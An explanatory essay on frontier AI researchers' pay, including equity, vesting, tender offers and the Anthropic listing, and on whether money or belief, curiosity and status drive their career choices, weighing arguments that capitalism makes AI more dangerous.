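# Money and the career choices of AI researchers: do stock grants drive them, and would lower pay deter them?

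## How AI researchers are paid, and the three questions in dispute

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Their researchers are among the best-paid employees in history, and most of their pay is stock in their employer. Some of them warn that the technology could end in catastrophe, which raises the question of why they keep building it. One answer is that researchers do the work because it makes them rich, so the danger is fundamentally a product of capitalism. The rival answer is that curiosity, belief, status and access to computing power matter more to researchers than money, and that most would continue for far less pay.

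People on both sides cite pay figures that are easy to misread. Two of these, neither of them a salary, are averages of $1.5 million a year for OpenAI and nearly $44 million per person for Anthropic. The two companies compete for the same people.

### How few people do the core research

These companies were small until recently. In late 2023, OpenAI had 770 employees and Anthropic had 300, according to The Information. OpenAI had roughly 4,000 by 2025, and Anthropic grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 by 30 September 2026.

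Only some of that staff design and train models; the others sell, support customers, write contracts or run the offices. OpenAI had around 30 researchers in London in February 2026, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*, and around 200 London staff in all by April, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces first permanent London office in UK expansion push*. The same share across the whole company would mean some 600 researchers. This is a guess because the mix of staff in London may be unusual and many engineers work on models without being called researchers. Still, the people whose career choices are in dispute probably number in the hundreds or low thousands at each company.

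### From salary to listed shares

Salary is the easiest part of the package to check. American employers who hire skilled foreigners on an H-1B visa must file the pay with the Department of Labor, and anyone can read the filings. From the 2025 filings for San Francisco, the Italian site Truenumbers calculated a median base salary for a "member of technical staff" of $315,000 at Anthropic and $325,000 at OpenAI. The median for software engineers at Google was $186,000. The samples are small (69, 78 and 99 posts) and cover visa hires only, and the Google title may not describe comparable work. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Salaries For H-1B Workers Revealed*, Anthropic filed much higher base salaries, $1.12 million and $1.38 million, for two members of technical staff in 2026, though the company uses that title across several departments.

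The rest is mostly equity, in the form of shares, promised shares or options to buy shares. A stock option is the right to buy a share later at an exercise price that the company sets when it grants the option. In an example from SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation*, an employee with a $10 exercise price gains $40 a share, before tax, by using the option when the share is worth $50. The option is not worth using if the share is worth less than $10. Early staff do best because their exercise prices are lower. The options that Anthropic granted through 2023 had an average exercise price of 52 cents, compared with $1.30 for those granted in 2024, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, a Reuters report. The company listed in November 2026 at $83 a share.

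A restricted stock unit, or RSU, is a promise to give an employee a share once certain conditions are met. The employee pays no exercise price, so an RSU has some value as long as the share does. Most of Anthropic's RSUs had two conditions, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* explains. The employee had to work for four years to earn the whole award, and the company had to go public before it delivered any of the shares.

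Options and RSUs vest, or become the employee's own, on a schedule, and an employee who leaves early loses whatever has not vested. Many technology companies spread this over four years, with nothing vesting until the end of the first. On a grant of 20,000 shares, an employee who leaves after 11 months keeps nothing, one who leaves after 12 months keeps 5,000, and one who leaves after two years keeps 10,000.

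Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, has a grant of this kind: 14 million options at $1.30, with a quarter vesting after one year and the rest monthly over the next three years. By the end of 2025 he could exercise 5.8 million of them, and 8.2 million had yet to vest, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The wait before any stock vests varies between companies. OpenAI's was six months, but it told staff late in 2025 that it would drop the wait. Anthropic's stock starts to vest after six months, Truenumbers reports, so Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic developer who resigned over safety in September 2026, in his fourth month, left with none.

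Vested shares in an unlisted company are still hard to turn into cash because they have no public market. Staff mostly depend on tender offers, organised sales in which investors or the company itself buy their shares for cash. In 2025 Anthropic let people with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares, with a limit of $2 million each (The Decoder, *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*). A much larger sale followed in April 2026, at $25.91 a share.

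A public listing gradually lets staff sell their shares on a daily market instead of in these occasional windows. Anthropic's staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and up to another 35% after the company's annual results. OpenAI remains private, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said it will not list in 2026, so its staff still usually sell stock through tender offers.

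### What the averages measure

The $1.5 million figure is OpenAI's stock pay alone for one year, averaged over about 4,000 people. The Wall Street Journal took it from financial data that OpenAI had shown investors in the summer of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*. The Journal compared it with the figures for 18 other large technology companies in the year before each went public. After inflation, OpenAI's average was about 34 times theirs. Its stock pay was also set to equal 46% of revenue, compared with a typical 6%.

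The number has two weaknesses. It is based on a projection for 2025, as The Decoder notes, and the final total may have been higher because OpenAI was sharing that projection in the same months that Meta began offering rivals' researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It is also a mean for everyone from star researchers to office staff. The growth began before Meta's offers. OpenAI told investors that its total stock compensation had risen more than fivefold in 2024, according to Muppidi in *OpenAI’s Stock Compensation Reflect Steep Costs of Talent Wars*.

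OpenAI's British subsidiary gives a firmer figure, because it must file accounts with Companies House, the public register, and these cover a completed year. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the subsidiary had an average of 110 staff that year and staff costs of £258 million, or about £2.3 million each. *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (Világgazdaság, 2026) breaks this down into £87.4 million in wages, £167.8 million in stock and £2.8 million in pensions and other benefits. That is roughly £795,000 in wages and £1.5 million in stock per person, compared with about £39,000 for the median full-time employee in Britain.

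The £168 million is the cost the company booked for its employees' stock that year, not cash they received, as the Swedish outlet Dagens PS points out. The wage figure is also surprisingly high, at about a million dollars per employee against a middle base salary of $325,000 in the San Francisco filings. Bonuses probably explain much of the gap, since OpenAI gave some research and engineering staff one-off payments in August 2025, a few of them worth millions. The average also hides differences between staff. The best packages go to the people who build the leading models, according to Xataka's *OpenAI ha tenido que hacer públicos sus salarios de Reino Unido*, which draws on the Guardian's reporting. The same office also employs sales, marketing and government-affairs staff, so a London researcher at OpenAI may well cost more than £2.3 million a year.

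Anthropic's figure of $44 million per employee needs the most care. On 30 September 2026 its staff held options on 1.77 billion shares and RSUs for another 1.03 billion. NDTV Profit multiplied the 2.8 billion shares by the listing price of $83 and divided the result, $232.5 billion, by 5,300 employees. The calculation ignores the options' exercise price, which averages $2.91 a share and would lower the figure by only about $1 million per employee.

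Vesting affects the average far more. Anthropic reported that its option holders had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September, of which $73 billion had vested. Dividing only the vested gains by 5,300 lowers the average to just under $14 million, at the share value of about $70 implied by those totals. The RSUs, more than a third of the pool, still required further service when the company listed.

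The money is also spread unevenly. Anthropic did not disclose individual holdings, so outsiders have estimated them. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimates that 598 employees other than the founders hold at least $100 million each. The research firm Sacra estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees hold at least $1 million in vested equity before tax. Reuters could not verify either number. If both are roughly right, fewer than 600 people together hold at least about $60 billion, while at least 2,500 of the 5,300 current employees have less than $1 million vested. The company's growth explains much of this unevenness, because more than four in five current employees joined after 2024 and so missed the cheapest options.

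Employees' wealth depends more on when they joined than on how senior they are. In May 2024 Anthropic advertised for an assistant to manage its leaders' calendars and expenses, at a salary of $140,000 to $190,000, and described equity as a major component of the pay on top of that. Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, expects early junior staff to do better than senior people who arrived just before the listing. The founders barely affect the average. Each of the seven holds between 231 million and 244 million shares (Gerut, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*), but only a few million of those are options or RSUs.

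Anthropic's personnel costs from July to September 2026 were $1.711 billion, about $1.1 billion of it stock. Teknofilo's *Anthropic gasta más de 95.000 € al mes por empleado* puts this at a little over $107,000 per employee per month, or about $1.3 million a year. This understates what staff were earning, because Anthropic booked no expense for its RSUs until the listing. The $44 million figure is too high, because it adds up grants from several years and values them all at a share price that had multiplied since the company made them.

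The value of a stock grant depends heavily on when it is measured. In June 2025 Anthropic granted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, 1,717,000 RSUs, which its filing values at $9.26 million. Although his job did not change, they were worth about $30 million by the end of that year and would be worth about $142 million at the listing price. Explaining a career choice requires knowing what the person expected the package to be worth when choosing, and none of the published averages include that.

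### Motive, response and system

The dispute over money and AI researchers' careers combines three questions that can have different answers, so better pay data would not settle it. The motive question is why researchers do the work. The response question is how their choices would change if their pay changed. The system question is what drives the companies and governments that employ them.

Consider two hypothetical researchers at the same company. Anna would do her research for a student's stipend, but when a rival offers to triple her pay for the same work with the same computing power, she moves because she gives up nothing she cares about. Ben works for the money, but when his pay is halved, he stays because every other job would pay him even less. An observer who saw only these choices would wrongly conclude that Anna is motivated by money and Ben by the research.

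Economists call the best other job a person could take their outside option. Reservation pay is the lowest pay at which the person would take or keep a given job. Any pay above that is economic rent, which the employer could cut without losing the person. A compensating differential is the extra pay a job must offer for its drawbacks, or the pay people give up for its attractions. If *O* is the pay in the outside option and *A* is the money value of the present job's non-pay advantages over that option (negative if they are outweighed by its disadvantages), then reservation pay is *R* = *O* − *A*, and the rent in a salary *W* is *W* − *R*.

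Suppose that a researcher earns $2 million a year and could earn $500,000 outside the field. If she values the colleagues and computing power at $200,000 a year, her reservation pay is $300,000 and her rent is $1.7 million. She would stay if her pay were cut by 80%, to $400,000. Suppose instead that she has the same salary and outside offers but thinks the work is harmful and wants an extra $300,000 a year to do it. Her reservation pay is then $800,000, and she would leave after the same cut.

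Labour supply elasticity is the percentage change in the number of people willing to do a job when its pay changes by one percent. If a 10% pay cut leads 2% of researchers to give up the job, the elasticity is 0.2. The elasticity depends heavily on who cuts pay. If one company does so alone, its researchers can move to a rival, and many may go. If every frontier AI company lowers pay together, the alternatives are jobs in ordinary software, finance or a university, and far fewer may leave. Researchers' willingness to switch employers for money is therefore weak evidence about whether they would leave the field if pay fell. A pay cut can also change what kind of people take the job, not only how many, which is called a selection effect.

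The system question would remain open even if no researcher were motivated by money. OpenAI's forecasts allow for a negative cash flow of $278 billion between 2026 and 2030, according to Világgazdaság. Investors and lenders must cover that gap, and they will want a return whatever motivates the researchers. Conversely, a government laboratory could hire people who care only about money and build the same systems without investors.

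## The case that money drives the work and capitalism creates the danger

People who blame money for the dangers of AI usually answer the motive question and the system question together. Their argument has four premises:

1. Researchers take jobs at frontier AI companies chiefly for the wealth.
2. The companies race each other because investors reward speed and market share.
3. Both pressures lead people to accept risks that the public bears.
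4. Changing the rewards, by paying researchers less or by ending private ownership of AI, would therefore reduce the danger.

Few people who make this case assert all four claims. They write much more about companies than about what researchers earn, and they disagree about what the danger is.

### What the holders of this view fear

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) that technology executives who imagine AI ending the world are really picturing unchecked capitalism. They had made "a devil in their own image", he wrote, as quoted in Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017). When the journalist Ezra Klein asked him four years later whether people should fear superintelligent AI, Chiang replied that most fears of technology are best understood as fears of how capitalism will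 use it, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. He finds it implausible that AI will improve itself without end, so the harm he expects is economic. According to TIME's summary of his argument, he thinks AI will widen inequality, weaken workers and strengthen a tech oligarchy unless the economy changes.

In his 2026 essay *Extinction-level capitalism*, Matthew Butterick explains the economic harm in more detail. Butterick, a lawyer and programmer who represents plaintiffs in lawsuits against AI companies, borrows the political theorist Langdon Winner's idea that a machine can change politics simply by working well. Winner's example was a mechanical tomato harvester that only the richer growers could afford. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973,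 and about 32,000 jobs disappeared.

Butterick expects AI to do the same to office work. Companies are spending an estimated $700 billion on AI in 2026, and he thinks only replacing paid workers on a large scale could justify it. He argues that people who can no longer earn would lose their bargaining power with employers, then their influence as voters, and would come to depend on whatever benefits the AI companies chose to give them. The extinction in his title is that of democracy. He considers human extinction a remote possibility, like a lightning strike.

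The view has spread well beyond essayists and into American politics. In *AI populism's warning shots*, the journalist Jasmine Sun (2026) gives the name "AI populism" to the belief that AI is an elite project the public should resist. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, she counted trade unionists, social conservatives, environmentalists and defenders of states' rights among the populists. They care little whether ChatGPT is useful, but they object that a few rich companies are gaining control at everyone else's expense, and they see AI as the latest case. A reply to Sun, *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, argues more simply that most of these people are angry at elites and have no particular theory of AI.

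Garrison Lovely's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), an essay in the socialist magazine Jacobin, ties capitalism to human extinction. Lovely, a journalist, wrote it partly to complain that the left had ignored the warnings of leading researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. He closes by describing the conflict as capitalism versus humanity, but he heads the economic part "Capitalism Makes It Worse", a more modest claim. Ending capitalism should end the danger if capitalism creates it, but would help by some unknown amount if capitalism only adds to a danger that any society building such systems would face.

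| | Researchers work for wealth | Investors drive the race | The public bears the risk | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang | Writes about owners and executives | Shareholders want lower labour costs | Workers | Structural economic change |
| Butterick | Makes no claim | Yes | Workers and voters | Taxes, organised labour, elections |
| AI populists, as Sun describes them | Accuse executives of profiting | Yes | Workers, children, neighbours of data centres | Limits on data centres and chatbots |
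| Lovely | Riches for some, glory for others | Yes | Everyone alive | Slower development under democratic control |

### Researchers and wealth

The first premise, that money drives the work, has the least support among the people who hold this view, because they also cite power, fame and immortality as motives. Lovely writes that profit-seekers will press on for riches, "or simply the glory" of creating superintelligence. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, told him that the appeal was a machine that would either make its builder a billionaire and ruler of the earth or kill everybody. Leahy also thought that some builders were risking other people's lives for a chance to live forever.

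Sun offers better support. She describes the populists with sympathy but does not count herself among them. She has interviewed researchers at frontier AI companies off the record, and knows many young workers who joined one because they feared ending up in a "permanent underclass". These are people who will have nothing to bargain with once AI can do their jobs, because they own no part of the companies that make it. Workers with this fear want equity as a kind of insurance for themselves and their children. Sun told 80,000 Hours that this fear, rather than ordinary liking for money, explains how much talent is flowing into a few companies.

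This version of the premise is hard to refute by pointing to researchers' convictions, because the more firmly people believe that AI will transform the economy, the more they should want a share of it. The strongest believers may therefore also be the most anxious for stock, and they would care less about a salary cut than about losing their equity.

Sun herself says that the talk of an underclass is partly a joke and that hope is the more common motive among researchers, who think AI will cure diseases, make goods cheap and free people from bad jobs. Her evidence comes from private conversations in one city. It shows that the fear of being left without a stake motivates some people, but she does not estimate how many.

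Lovely gives one case in which pay seems to have changed an outcome. In 2017 the founders of DeepMind, which Google had bought, grew worried about what Google would do with their inventions and tried to break away. Google raised the salaries and stock awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed, according to the New York Times report he cites. This suggests that the raises overcame the founders' objections, but because Google owned the company, they may have been unable to break away whatever they were paid.

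Large pay packages do not show that money drives the work, because much of the pay may be economic rent, meaning more than it would take to get researchers to do the job. Better evidence would be researchers who take the richer of two offers when it means giving up something they value, such as computing power, good colleagues or the freedom to publish. Evidence that people without a financial stake behave differently from colleagues in the same jobs would also help.

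### Companies and investors

Lovely's account of the companies is stronger. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all began as independent organisations with a mission. Training large models costs more than donors will give, so each took money from a technology giant or sold itself to one. By the time he wrote, Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI, and Google and Amazon had committed up to $6 billion to Anthropic. One developer at a leading company told him that its leaders saw profit mainly as a way to raise funds, because they expected AI to make money pointless, but that the investors pressed for profit anyway.

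Competition adds a second pressure, because a cautious company loses customers to a faster one. When Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine in early 2023, Google declared a "code red", accepted more risk than before and hurried to release its own chatbot, Bard. Staff had objected, and some had called Bard a pathological liar in internal discussions. A Google researcher told Lovely that, in the rush for market share, the company treated safety as "a kind of silly distraction".

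OpenAI's founders had anticipated this. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told Klein in 2021 that the incentive for unlimited profit had made them nervous, and they had put the company under a nonprofit board with a duty to humanity. That board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Microsoft offered jobs to him and the entire staff, most of whom signed a letter threatening to accept, and he returned within a week. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Lovely takes this as proof that money prevails, though he also reports that the board acted because it distrusted Altman and had no immediate safety concern.

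Sun cites Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese companies as a counterexample. The market would reward such sales, but Anthropic declines them because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not want authoritarian governments to have frontier AI. She thinks so few people build these systems that their personal beliefs can decide large questions. Her example does not overturn the premise, since a company can decline some customers and still race for the rest. A proper test would compare how the same company behaved before and after taking outside money, or how companies with different owners responded to the same rival's launch.

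### Sincere people in a racing industry

The questions of motive and system are separate, so someone can accept the claim about companies and reject the one about researchers. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, says in Lovely's essay that intentions hardly matter under such intense competition. If he is right, even a company staffed entirely by people willing to work for a modest wage would cut corners, because otherwise it would lose its funding or its customers. A reader commenting on Sun's article made the same point from the populist side, writing that even executives with moral scruples must follow the logic of the market.

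Butterick uses the Grand Canyon to explain how a system can produce a result that nobody in it wants. Water flows downhill and carries dirt with it, and after five million years there is a canyon, although nobody intended one. His argument requires only that each company finds it cheaper to replace workers before its competitors do, and it holds even if the engineers aren't greedy.

Researchers could also be greedy without racing. If investors had promised to pay out nothing until outside inspectors approved each model, researchers who cared only about wealth would have a financial reason to be careful.

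Stock connects the two claims because it gives employees the same interest as investors. Altman's dismissal, which set off the OpenAI revolt, disrupted a planned tender offer that valued the company at $86 billion. Employees who signed the letter might have been protecting that sale, or they might have liked Altman and wanted the work to continue. Microsoft's job offer made signing safe in either case. The episode is consistent with both motives, so it cannot show which one led employees to sign. It would help to know whether employees with no shares to sell signed as readily as those with millions at stake.

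### Who bears the risk

The third premise is a claim about externalities, the economists' term for harm that falls on outsiders. Suppose that releasing a new model would earn a company's shareholders $3 billion but carried a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so society should not want the release. But the shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth. If that is $200 billion, their expected loss is $2 billion, and the release leaves them $1 billion ahead on average. A researcher with $5 million of the stock would also come out ahead on average, gaining $75,000 from the release against an expected loss of $50,000.

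Nobody in this example is wicked or wrong about the odds. Companies can also work to keep the balance of gains and losses in their favour. According to Lovely, Microsoft was influential in a failed lobbying effort to keep general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, out of the European Union's AI law.

This reasoning is weaker for extinction, since shareholders and researchers would die with everyone else. Many of them say they take this risk seriously. Lovely cites a 2022 survey in which nearly half of machine learning researchers gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, and Sun says such estimates are not unusual inside the companies. It is hard to see why anyone would accept that chance of death for a salary.

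Sun's interviews suggest that many researchers believe somebody will build superintelligence whatever they do. If resigning would not change the risk, a researcher has only the private benefits to weigh. Someone who reasons this way might take the job for the pay, for the chance to make the result a little safer, or for both. Either motive would be enough, and the pay would not have to be large. Separately, owning stock may lead insiders to believe the danger is smaller.

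Defenders of the premise need cases in which a company knew of a serious danger and accepted it for commercial reasons. Lovely's comparison is ExxonMobil, whose scientists had established by 1977 that its products were warming the climate. Bard is weaker evidence, because the problem the staff knew about was bad answers. A company that will release an unreliable chatbot to keep up with a rival might still hold back a model it thought could help someone make a bioweapon.

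### Whether different rewards would help

Proposals to pay researchers less follow from the premise that money drives the work. Neither Lovely nor Butterick makes such a proposal, perhaps because the premise is weak. Anyone who did would have to say how many researchers would leave after a general pay cut, and whether those most worried about the risk would leave first.

The second premise implies ending private ownership, but people who hold this view disagree about that step. Butterick would rather tax the AI companies than have the state own part of them. He argues that a government with shares would hesitate to regulate companies it profited from. He compares AI with oil, which has often made governments less answerable to their citizens because they no longer needed to tax them. Venezuela was a stable democracy until Hugo Chávez used the national oil company's revenues to entrench himself.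 Norway, with fifty years of careful planning, did far better, but Butterick thinks oil has made even its public finances less disciplined.

Lovely puts more trust in public control. His publisher, OR Books, says his 2026 book *Obsolete* offers a plan for deciding the future of AI democratically. In his essay he reports a much more drastic proposal from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the idea that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky would put the world's AI hardware in a few data centres under international supervision. That would end the commercial race, but it would also restrain governments and armies, so it is not a remedy for capitalism alone. Critics of the view that capitalism creates the danger reply that states would race each other even without investors, as they did with nuclear weapons.

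The populists' demands would affect the companies directly. By February 2026 lawmakers in six states had proposed moratoriums on data centres, according to Sun's *my week with the AI populists*. Fewer data centres would mean less computing power and slower progress, unless the companies built elsewhere, as Sun's friends in the industry expect. Sun favours sharing out the proceeds, and half jokes about a cheque in the post from OpenAI and the president. This could address Chiang's fears and some of Butterick's. It would not reduce the risk of extinction, because shared ownership would not make an uncontrollable system safer.

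### Sincere warnings and the charge of marketing

One objection is that this view treats every warning from an AI company as an advertisement, because a product that might end the world must be powerful. Some critics of the industry do argue along these lines. Sarah Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told Lovely that talk of extinction was a way to "take all the air out of the room" and prevent action on present harms. Sun says her editors almost always ask whether a claim about what AI can do is just marketing. Chiang thinks executives fear a ruthless machine because they are ruthless themselves.

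Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a blog post replying to Chiang, points out that this likeness proves nothing about the machine. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but that doesn't mean they can never exist. The reply is sound, but someone can reject Chiang's account of what executives are thinking and still hold that capitalism makes AI more dangerous.

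Lovely's case does not depend on the warnings being marketing, since he believes them. He looked at who had signed the 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Most of the nearly 700 signatories were academics. Only one ran a publicly traded company, which made a productivity app. Nobody from Amazon, Apple or IBM signed, and no Meta executive did. He asks why the leaders of the technology giants did not sign if they wanted to spread the idea. Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI risk at the foundation Open Philanthropy, told him that the belief itself goes against the industry's interests, because a company that might kill everyone needs very strict laws.

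Sun acknowledges that some warnings were commercially useful. For years the companies were talking mainly to investors and recruits, and because the best researchers cared a great deal about safety, even an executive who cared little about it had reason to profess concern. She tests the warnings by asking people who have no money at stake, and finds that many outside experts are as worried as the companies about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

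Altman's statements became more reassuring during 2023, which does not fit the idea that fear sells. In January he described the worst case for AI as "lights out for all of us". In May, under oath before the Senate, he did not mention extinction when answering a similar question. By November, with OpenAI closer to making a profit, he said that he did not think people would go extinct and that things were going to be great. Lovely thinks Altman adjusted his message as he came closer to power and profit.

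## The case that belief, curiosity and status matter more than pay

People were trying to build general AI long before it paid well. DeepMind's founders nearly ran out of money early on because venture capitalists would not back a firm with no product or business plan. Luke Nosek of Founders Fund finally put in millions because he believed general AI was possible, as Jasmine Sun told 80,000 Hours. At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend. Benton (2026), whom Hubinger used to manage, writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that Hubinger has worked on these problems for almost a decade and began long before language models made money.

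The view that pay is secondary rests on people like these. The strongest version is that the work offers hard problems, enormous computers and a chance to influence events, and that only a handful of companies can offer all three. On this view, the job's non-pay advantages (*A* in the formula for reservation pay) are so large that most researchers would stay in the job for far less than they earn.

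Pioneers are a skewed sample, though, because only people with reasons other than money took the work while the pay was poor. Most of Anthropic's current staff joined after 2024, when large stock grants were on offer. They may share the pioneers' motives, but the pioneers' careers are weak evidence that they do.

### Curiosity and computing power

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped to found modern AI, thinks curiosity drives researchers. He told Fortune that they pursue "little goals", such as making a computer recognise things in images or generate a convincing video, and do not start by asking what will become of humanity. The owners of the companies, he said, want short-term profits (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies aren't concerned with the AI endgame*). Hinton has been both a researcher and an owner. He sold his company to Google, and left Google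 in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal and another of the field's founders, set out early in his career to find a few simple principles that could explain intelligence, much as the laws of physics explain the physical world. He told CBS News that he found this aim very exciting (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*). He now thinks the excitement misled him. In an open letter of October 2026, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, he admits that he played down colleagues' warnings for years so that he could "keep doing the work I loved". He does not mention money. If his account is right, love of the work can lead researchers to dismiss a danger even when they own no stock.

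Curiosity leads researchers to companies partly because many of the experiments they want to run need thousands of GPUs, the specialised chips that train AI models. Fortune (2024) reported that large technology companies were offering access to these chips as well as multimillion-dollar pay, at a time when the best packages reportedly reached $10 million. A researcher who wants to study the most capable models has to work where those models are, and a pay cut would not change that.

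This supports the idea that most researchers would stay for less pay, but capitalism may still be to blame. The companies buy their chips with investors' money, so a researcher who cares only about computing power will still end up at a company that investors have chosen to fund.

### Hope, and the belief that someone will build it anyway

The researchers Hinton describes hardly think about where their work will lead, but those Sun has met talk about it at length, perhaps because the prospect looks much closer now than it did when Hinton was training students. The hopes she described to 80,000 Hours include cures, cheap goods, immortality and a life of leisure on a basic income, and those who hold them are willing to accept some years of disruption in return.

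Someone who expects AI to save billions of people from disease may think a 10% chance of catastrophe worth taking. Sun says she would not build the technology at those odds. Some people take the job without accepting that trade-off. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the foundation Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. In Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and says its benefits do not currently justify the risk for any company.

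People with such doubts often carry on because they believe somebody will build superintelligence anyway, a view Sun calls techno-determinism. In her New York Times essay *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, Sun (2026) reports that the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, argued that people can only choose between hastening the revolution and waiting for others to start it. The reasoning is gentler at Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution. If the company dropped out, OpenAI, xAI and Google would race on, so a worried researcher might as well stay and make one of the products safer. Techno-determinism also lowers the minimum pay people will accept, because someone who thinks the harm will happen anyway needs little extra money to take part in it.

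The argument has two problems. Sun attributes $100 million pay packages to how few people have the skills to build these systems. But if researchers are that scarce, one who left the field would be hard to replace, and the work would slow a little. The other problem is that each company cites its rivals as the reason it cannot stop. Yet Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that the chief executives of frontier AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026. If they meant it, the race continues because the companies have failed to agree to stop, and agreements are possible. Benton notes, however, that companies restraining themselves together could face antitrust claims.

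### Status, and the wish for AI to take over

What earns status varies across the industry. Among start-ups and venture capitalists, Sun says, "doomer" has become the lowest-status label. She describes a fashion for "vice signalling", in which founders win attention by advertising the harm they might do. One start-up, Cluely, used the slogan "Cheat on everything". She worries that this steers impressionable young people away from safety work.

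The insult has less force inside the frontier AI companies, where many people are worried themselves and prestige comes from the employer. Sun describes Anthropic as one of the most desirable places to work in San Francisco because it combines very fast growth with high-minded principles. An employee replying to Carlsmith's post listed a "stable high-status job" among the pressures on their own judgement, along with their social circle and the pleasure of being in the know, but was sure that stock mattered far less. Another commenter replied that people are bad at judging what influences them, which applies to every motive in the dispute.

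Status is also hard to separate from pay. These jobs have high status partly because they pay so well, and if pay fell at every frontier AI company, their status would probably fall somewhat too.

A few people keep working on AI because they would not mind it replacing humanity. Sun calls these views "successionist-lite". At one conference a man told her that he was less worried about what would happen to humans than about "the monkeys", meaning people, still running things. Another influential figure said he was more interested in what AI systems would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. Lower pay or a warning of extinction would do little to deter someone who sincerely thought this way. Sun stresses that the view is rare, and she describes the two men only as prominent in the AI world, so they may not work on frontier models.

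### How Sun did her interviews

Much of the evidence for these motives comes from off-the-record interviews that Sun did as a personal project. She talked for about an hour at a time with researchers from frontier AI companies, including friends, acquaintances and strangers. She asked how optimistic they were, what they expected AI to do to the world, and what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with B grades and no special talent for coding.

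Almost everyone, whatever their politics, told her they had no idea. They thought it was a frightening time to be young and that few jobs might be left. Most people she knows in the industry expect AI to displace many workers within a few years, even when they disagree about what comes after.

She used these and other interviews for her Times essay. She did more than 50 in total over two and a half months, according to *notes on AI, labor, and China*, a post in her newsletter, jasmi.news. Interviewees included economists and policy experts as well as technical researchers, so the total is not the number of researchers who explained their careers to her.

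The promise of secrecy made people more candid. Sun writes that sources in the industry were much gloomier in private and "suddenly became optimists once I turned on the mic". She told Truex in *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?* that some wanted her to publish worries their employers would not let them voice. She also spent four years at the technology company Substack, and many of her friends work in AI, which helps her get honest answers. Her interviews are therefore good evidence that a motive exists and of how people reason their way to it.

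Sun's conversations are poor evidence of how common it is. She did not draw her subjects at random, and friends of a writer in San Francisco may be more reflective or gloomier than their colleagues. She also had more chances to hear from people who had taken the jobs than from those who had turned them down. Outsiders cannot check off-the-record remarks. People also tend to give flattering reasons for what they do, so a researcher who talks of curing disease deserves a little more doubt than one who admits to wanting the money. Surveys can reach more researchers, but people tend to give flattering reasons there too.

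### Equity as a stake in the future

The admissions about money were partly about worry over the future. Young workers who fear a permanent underclass think they have only a brief period to build up wealth before machines do all the work and everyone stays in whatever class they have reached. Yash Kadadi, a 23-year-old start-up founder, said that this year might be a person's last chance to take part.

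The fear seems to affect people's career decisions. A doctoral student at Berkeley told Sun that about half of her cohort had decided to finish early for jobs at frontier AI companies and had chosen dissertation topics to suit. Sun has also watched independent writers and policy advocates leave their work for the same employers. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told her that people see few other chances to make money in future, so they take jobs they may find distasteful. The Berkeley figure is one student's impression of one group, and the students may have had several reasons for their choices.

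This money motive depends heavily on beliefs about AI. Suppose a researcher expects to earn $200,000 a year for another 30 years, or $6 million in all. A stock grant worth $2 million would add a third to that. If she came to believe that AI would make her skills worthless in five years, she would expect only $1 million in wages. The same grant would then triple her expected future income and matter far more to her, even though she likes money no more than before.

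For a researcher who fears losing her work to AI, stock in an AI company is better protection than cash. If AI takes over most work, her wages will disappear but her shares will soar, and if AI disappoints, the shares may fall but she will still have a career. This works only if people survive, so a researcher who wants a stake is preparing for a future in which AI makes people less equal but doesn't kill them.

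Someone who thinks AI is a bubble should prefer cash and sell any shares at the first tender offer, while someone who thinks it will transform the world should want to keep them. Greed and mission can therefore lead to the same choice, though people usually treat them as opposing motives.

Carlsmith decided to accept Anthropic's stock after a commenter challenged him about the conflict of interest. He wanted money to give away and to pay for his own projects, and he also cited security, his family and perhaps having children. He said that some of these reasons were altruistic and others were not.

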